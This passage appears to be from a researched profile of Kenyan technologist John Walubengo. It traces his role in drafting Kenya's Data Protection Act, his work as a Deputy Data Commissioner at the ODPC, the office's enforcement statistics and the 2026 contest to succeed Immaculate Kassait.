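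His dates are less reliable. He wrote that the drafts were ready for the public after about nine months, but the ministry's deadline for comments was 19 September 2018, four months after the first Gazette notice. He may have been counting the months to the final version. He also wrote that a data protection bill had been in Parliament for over ten years, while Techweez (2018) dated the initial draft to 2012 or 2013 and reported that it had lapsed. By November 2018 there was also a competing bill from the Senate's ICT committee.

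The taskforce's consultation was likely to miss many of the people whose data the law would protect, including people the government would soon ask to register for the Huduma Namba. Walubengo recommended public meetings in many parts of a country, but acknowledged that tight budgets would push most of the consultation online, with face-to-face sessions for key contributors. By the figures Nyabola cites, Kenya's internet subscription rate was just over 41% in 2018.

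In *Public Participation*, a study for KICTANet, Githaiga, Mwanzia and Kapiyo (2021) assessed how the Act was made, along with two other ICT policy processes. They found strengths, including diversity and a search for consensus, but also shortcomings, including limited openness and accessibility. The taskforce does not seem to have replied. The nearest thing to a reply is Walubengo's remark about budgets, which he may have written before the assessment came out.

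KICTANet was also close to the process it was judging. Around the time the ministry created the taskforce, Githaiga (2018), in *KICTANet's draft policy brief on data protection in Kenya*, asked list members to comment on the network's proposals by 25 May. The finished brief, KICTANet's *Data protection in Kenya* (2018), thanks Walubengo for his feedback. He probably advised the network and the government on data protection within a few months of each other, if not at the same time. This is a normal way for KICTANet to influence policy, but the overlap makes it harder to tell where an idea began.

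After the taskforce finished, the bill still needed approval from the Cabinet and Parliament. According to *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, from Kenya's Ministry of Sports, the government expedited the law after people raised concerns about the safety of the data it was collecting for the Huduma Namba scheme. The president assented to the Act on 8 November 2019. It is unclear how much of the taskforce's wording survived, and no evidence links any particular clause to Walubengo.

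The Blockchain and AI Taskforce, on which Walubengo served, had recommended the Huduma Namba scheme. His other taskforce, on data protection, had worked on the legislation that led to the Data Protection Act, which the High Court then applied against the scheme. Walubengo had wanted both the scheme and the law.

Walubengo was not on the next taskforce, which began work on regulations under the Act in January 2021 (Abuya, 2021). Immaculate Kassait chaired it, and KICTANet's copy of the membership list includes Obam but not Walubengo. Walubengo later joined the regulator that the Act created, and ODPC (2026) lists him as Deputy Data Commissioner.

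## What does he do now at Kenya's data protection regulator?

Walubengo is one of several Deputy Data Commissioners at the ODPC, which he had joined by November 2024. In July 2025 he was in charge of compliance, which largely means getting organisations to register with the office and follow the Data Protection Act before anyone complains about them. In 2026 he seems to have applied to be Data Commissioner, but the job went to Lydia Chelagat, the head of legal services at the telecoms regulator.

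### Registration, complaints and fines

The Act, which the Parliament of Kenya passed in 2019, covers computer records and paper files that belong to a filing system. It also applies to organisations abroad that handle the data of people in Kenya. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a "data controller", and one that handles the data on a controller's behalf is a "data processor". For example, a hospital is the controller of its patients' files, and a company that stores them for the hospital is a processor.

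To register, an organisation opens an account on the ODPC's website, states whether it is a controller, a processor or both, describes itself, uploads documents such as its company registration, and pays. The resulting certificate mainly shows that the ODPC knows the organisation exists, because the steps the office advertises don't include an inspection. A January 2026 report on the news site allAfrica described the certificate as a sign that the holder meets the law's requirements, which seems too generous.

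The office also handles complaints. In a parting interview with Capital FM in November 2026, Immaculate Kassait, the first Data Commissioner, said staff check whether a complaint falls within the office's powers before investigating it. The office's decision is called a determination. It can also issue an enforcement notice, which orders an organisation to fix a problem, or a penalty notice, which fines it, and it can order compensation for the person harmed. Kassait said the size of a fine depends on how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the organisation had done it before and whether it had tried to repair the damage.

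The maximum fine is 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*. A bank with a turnover of 50 billion shillings can therefore be fined at most 0.01% of it, compared with 1% for a company with a turnover of 50 million. The fine alone is unlikely to worry Kenya's largest holders of personal data, although compensation orders and bad publicity might.

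The latest totals found are the ones Kassait gave in January 2026. ODPC's *Newsletter Issue 9* (2024) has figures from 14 months earlier.

| Total since the office began work | November 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations registered | 7,223 | over 15,000 |
| Determinations | 68 | 357 |
| Enforcement notices | 68 | 134 |
| Penalty notices | 11 | 20 |
| Cases settled by mediation or similar means | 21 | 84 |

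By January 2026 the office had also received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders. Registrations had roughly doubled, which is the change closest to Walubengo's work, though no source credits him with it. The rise in determinations may be smaller than reported, because the newsletter gives the same number for determinations and enforcement notices, so one figure could be a mistake.

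Few complaints end in a formal decision. Gichana (2025), in *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy*, reported that the office had resolved 6,516 of 6,817 complaints, or 96%, and called this notable by local standards. Her other figures match the newsletter's, so both sources probably describe the same period, when the office had made only 68 determinations and settled 21 cases. Nearly all the "resolved" complaints must have ended some other way. Many may have fallen outside the office's powers, or staff may have resolved them informally. The 96% figure therefore shows that the office closes most complaints, but gives little indication of how often complainants get what they asked for.

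### When he joined, and in which post

The earliest dated evidence of Walubengo in the job is from 19 November 2024, when he spoke on a panel about the future of data protection at a conference the ODPC and Amnesty International held to mark five years of the Act. The ODPC newsletter lists him as a Deputy Data Commissioner. No announcement of his appointment has turned up. His 2022 biography still describes him as a lecturer, so he probably joined between then and the conference. In August 2024 he publicly criticised the government's inaction on cryptocurrency, which might mean he had not yet joined the ODPC, but he had long been willing to criticise ministries.

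The newsletter also lists him as chair of a data governance working group under the ICT ministry. This is slightly at odds with his 2015 case for keeping regulators independent of ministers, since nine years later he was working for a regulator while leading a group for the ministry. A specialist at the regulator is a sensible choice to chair such a group, as few people know the subject better. Still, the ODPC is closer to the ministry than his 2015 argument suggests it should be. In February 2026 Kassait signed a yearly performance contract with the government through the same ministry, according to ODPC's *Data Bulletin* (2026). Gichana lists political interference and low public trust in the office's independence among its problems.

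Sources disagree about his portfolio. ODPC's *Data Bulletin* (2025), which covers early July that year, twice describes him as the deputy in charge of compliance. Afrobitcoin's profile gives his area as research, policy and quality assurance, but it is undated, so it is unclear which portfolio came first or whether he held both at once.

A reorganisation could explain the difference. Until 2025 the office had four technical directorates, each under a Deputy Data Commissioner. Its strategic plan, launched that July, added a Senior Deputy Data Commissioner above them, along with new assistant posts. Walubengo may have switched from the compliance portfolio then. But no source describes such a move, and the March 2026 bulletin gives his title only as "Deputy Data Commissioner".

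The new rank also changed his position among his colleagues. Oscar Otieno, who handles complaints and enforcement, was a deputy like Walubengo in 2024. By April 2026, Otieno and Festus Musyoki were both Senior Deputies, according to ODPC's *Data Bulletin*, Issue 22 (2026). The same issue mentions a Deputy Data Commissioner named John Lokwawi, who told private schools that compliance is a continuous journey. Lokwawi's remarks could easily be misattributed to Walubengo, but they are different people.

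There is no sign that Walubengo has written his Nation column since he joined the regulator. He may still teach, since Strathmore's 2026 staff list includes a John Walubengo who may be the same person.

### The letters after his name

The March 2026 bulletin calls him "John Walubengo (OGW)". OGW stands for the Order of the Grand Warrior, a state honour that the president confers. Official lists place it after the Order of the Golden Heart and the Order of the Burning Spear. The Kenya Gazette's *Award of Orders, Decorations and Medals* (2025) names 164 new members for December of that year, including soldiers, police officers and professors, and gives the general reason as "distinguished and outstanding services rendered to the nation".

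Walubengo is not among them, nor is he on the December 2022 list published by the Kenyan broadcaster K24 in K24 Digital's *List*. The ODPC printed no honour after his name in November 2024 or July 2025, although it printed Kassait's both times and another deputy's the first time. This suggests that he received the award between July 2025 and March 2026, but he is not on the December 2025 list, where it would be most likely to appear. He may have received it on another occasion, or he may have received it earlier and the ODPC left it out. The date and reason for the award remain unknown.

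### Farm employers, and a talk on AI

On 1 July 2025 the ODPC's Nakuru office and the Agricultural Employers Association began a two-day registration drive in Naivasha, a town known for its flower farms. Large farms concern a privacy regulator because they keep identity numbers, pay records and often medical details for hundreds of workers. Staff explained how to register as a data controller or processor. According to the ODPC bulletin, Walubengo said the office would take the event to other parts of the country and help organisations in other sectors register on the spot. The bulletin gives no figure for how many farms signed up.

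Two weeks later, on 16 July, he gave a talk on Kassait's behalf at the Smart Government Summit in Nairobi, titled "Smart Regulations for Data, AI and Digital Platforms". Because he was standing in for Kassait, the talk is better evidence of the office's position than of his own. He said that data protection is not meant to stifle innovation, and that the ODPC would set up a regulatory sandbox to encourage products designed with privacy in mind.

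The ODPC's sandbox is more cautious than the one his blockchain taskforce recommended, because companies would still have to meet data protection standards. They would therefore gain mostly advice, and perhaps some confidence that the regulator won't punish them later. It is unclear whether the sandbox has opened.

His next reported appearance was on 10 March 2026, in a live audio discussion on X hosted by Nation Media Group, the publisher of his old column. Lawyers, technologists and human rights advocates discussed data breaches, consent forms, and apps that ask for more information than their users realise. The ODPC bulletin confirms that Walubengo took part, but attributes the points made only to "speakers" and "participants", so it is unclear which, if any, were his. The same is true of the 2024 panel, where he appeared alongside Victor Kapiyo of KICTANet, who had co-written a study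 of the shortcomings in how the Act was made.

### Blockchain, AI and a possible second regulator

Afrobitcoin reports that Walubengo continues to research blockchain, including bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, "from a regulatory point of view". No statement he has made about blockchain or cryptocurrencies as a Deputy Data Commissioner has turned up. This is a pity, because the main attraction of a blockchain in his columns, that nobody could alter an entry, is hard to reconcile with his new job. Kenyans have the right to ask an organisation to correct or delete inaccurate data about them.

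Engineers can partly solve this by keeping the personal details in an ordinary database and putting only a short code computed from them on the blockchain. If someone tampers with the details, the code no longer matches. If the person has a right to deletion, the database's operator can delete the details, leaving a code that means little by itself. Lawyers disagree about whether that code counts as personal data. A land registry would also be harder to run this way, since the banks and lawyers who check a sale need to see who owns the plot.

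The office's clearest recent view on AI comes from Kassait, who told Capital FM that the ODPC had issued guidance on acceptable uses of AI and practices to avoid. She also questioned whether companies that train AI on personal information tell people about the new use. Walubengo proposed nearly the same rule in 2018, when he wrote that anyone collecting data should explain the purpose. It would apply to his own favourite example from that year, a program that learns to read chest X-rays, because patients give a hospital their X-rays to find out what is wrong with them, and training a program is a different purpose.

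The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, would create a separate AI Commissioner. The Data Protection Act already applies to automated handling of personal data, so an AI system that screens job applicants or borrowers could fall under both the new commissioner and the ODPC. Unless the two agree on who leads, a company might face two investigations over one system, or each office might leave the case to the other. A separate regulator could still be useful because the ODPC has no clear power to examine AI systems that do harm without using personal data, such as one that misjudges the safety of a bridge. Walubengo does not seem to have commented publicly on the Bill.

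### The contest for the top job

The Data Commissioner serves a single six-year term. Kassait took office in November 2020 (Abuya, 2020, *Immaculate Kassait Data Commissioner Tenure Starts Following Swearing-In Ceremony*), so her term ended in November 2026.

The Public Service Commission, which recruits for senior government posts, received 152 applications to succeed her and shortlisted 13 people. Capital FM's *MCK boss among 13 shortlisted for Data Commissioner role* (2026) lists a "Nyonges John Walubengo" among them. He had probably applied before, in 2020, when the post was new. The commission shortlisted ten of the 206 applicants that year, and the Kenyan news site Khusoko lists a "John Walubengo Nyongesa" alongside Kassait, who got the job.

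Neither list gives the man's occupation, so the identification depends on his name. It is fairly safe, because both lists have the same three names, with one shortened, and both contests were for a job that suited a former member of the Data Protection Taskforce. The 2026 shortlist also includes an "Otieno Oscar Onyango", who is probably the Senior Deputy. If so, at least two of the ODPC's senior staff wanted to lead it.

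The commission held interviews on 5 October, and President William Ruto's nomination of Chelagat became public on 9 November. She had been corporation secretary and director of legal services at the Communications Authority, the regulator whose independence Walubengo defended in 2015. Parliament had approved her by 2 December, according to Capital FM, which called this the last legislative hurdle. As of 5 December there was no report that she had been sworn in.

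There is no sign that Walubengo ran the office after Kassait's term ended, and a Senior Deputy would have been the more natural choice. The last official mention of him as a deputy is from March 2026. He has presumably stayed in the post, since no source reports that he left.

Kihaki reports in *Data Commissioner nominee pledges tougher privacy enforcement, proposes camera-free church zones* that Chelagat has promised tougher enforcement, large public awareness campaigns and camera-free zones in churches. A lack of money may limit how much of this she can do. Gichana put the cost of the office's five-year plan at 12.64 billion shillings, of which 3.675 billion, or 29%, had no source of funding. The plan includes increasing the number of regional offices from seven to 13. A regional office organised the Naivasha drive that Walubengo promised to repeat elsewhere.
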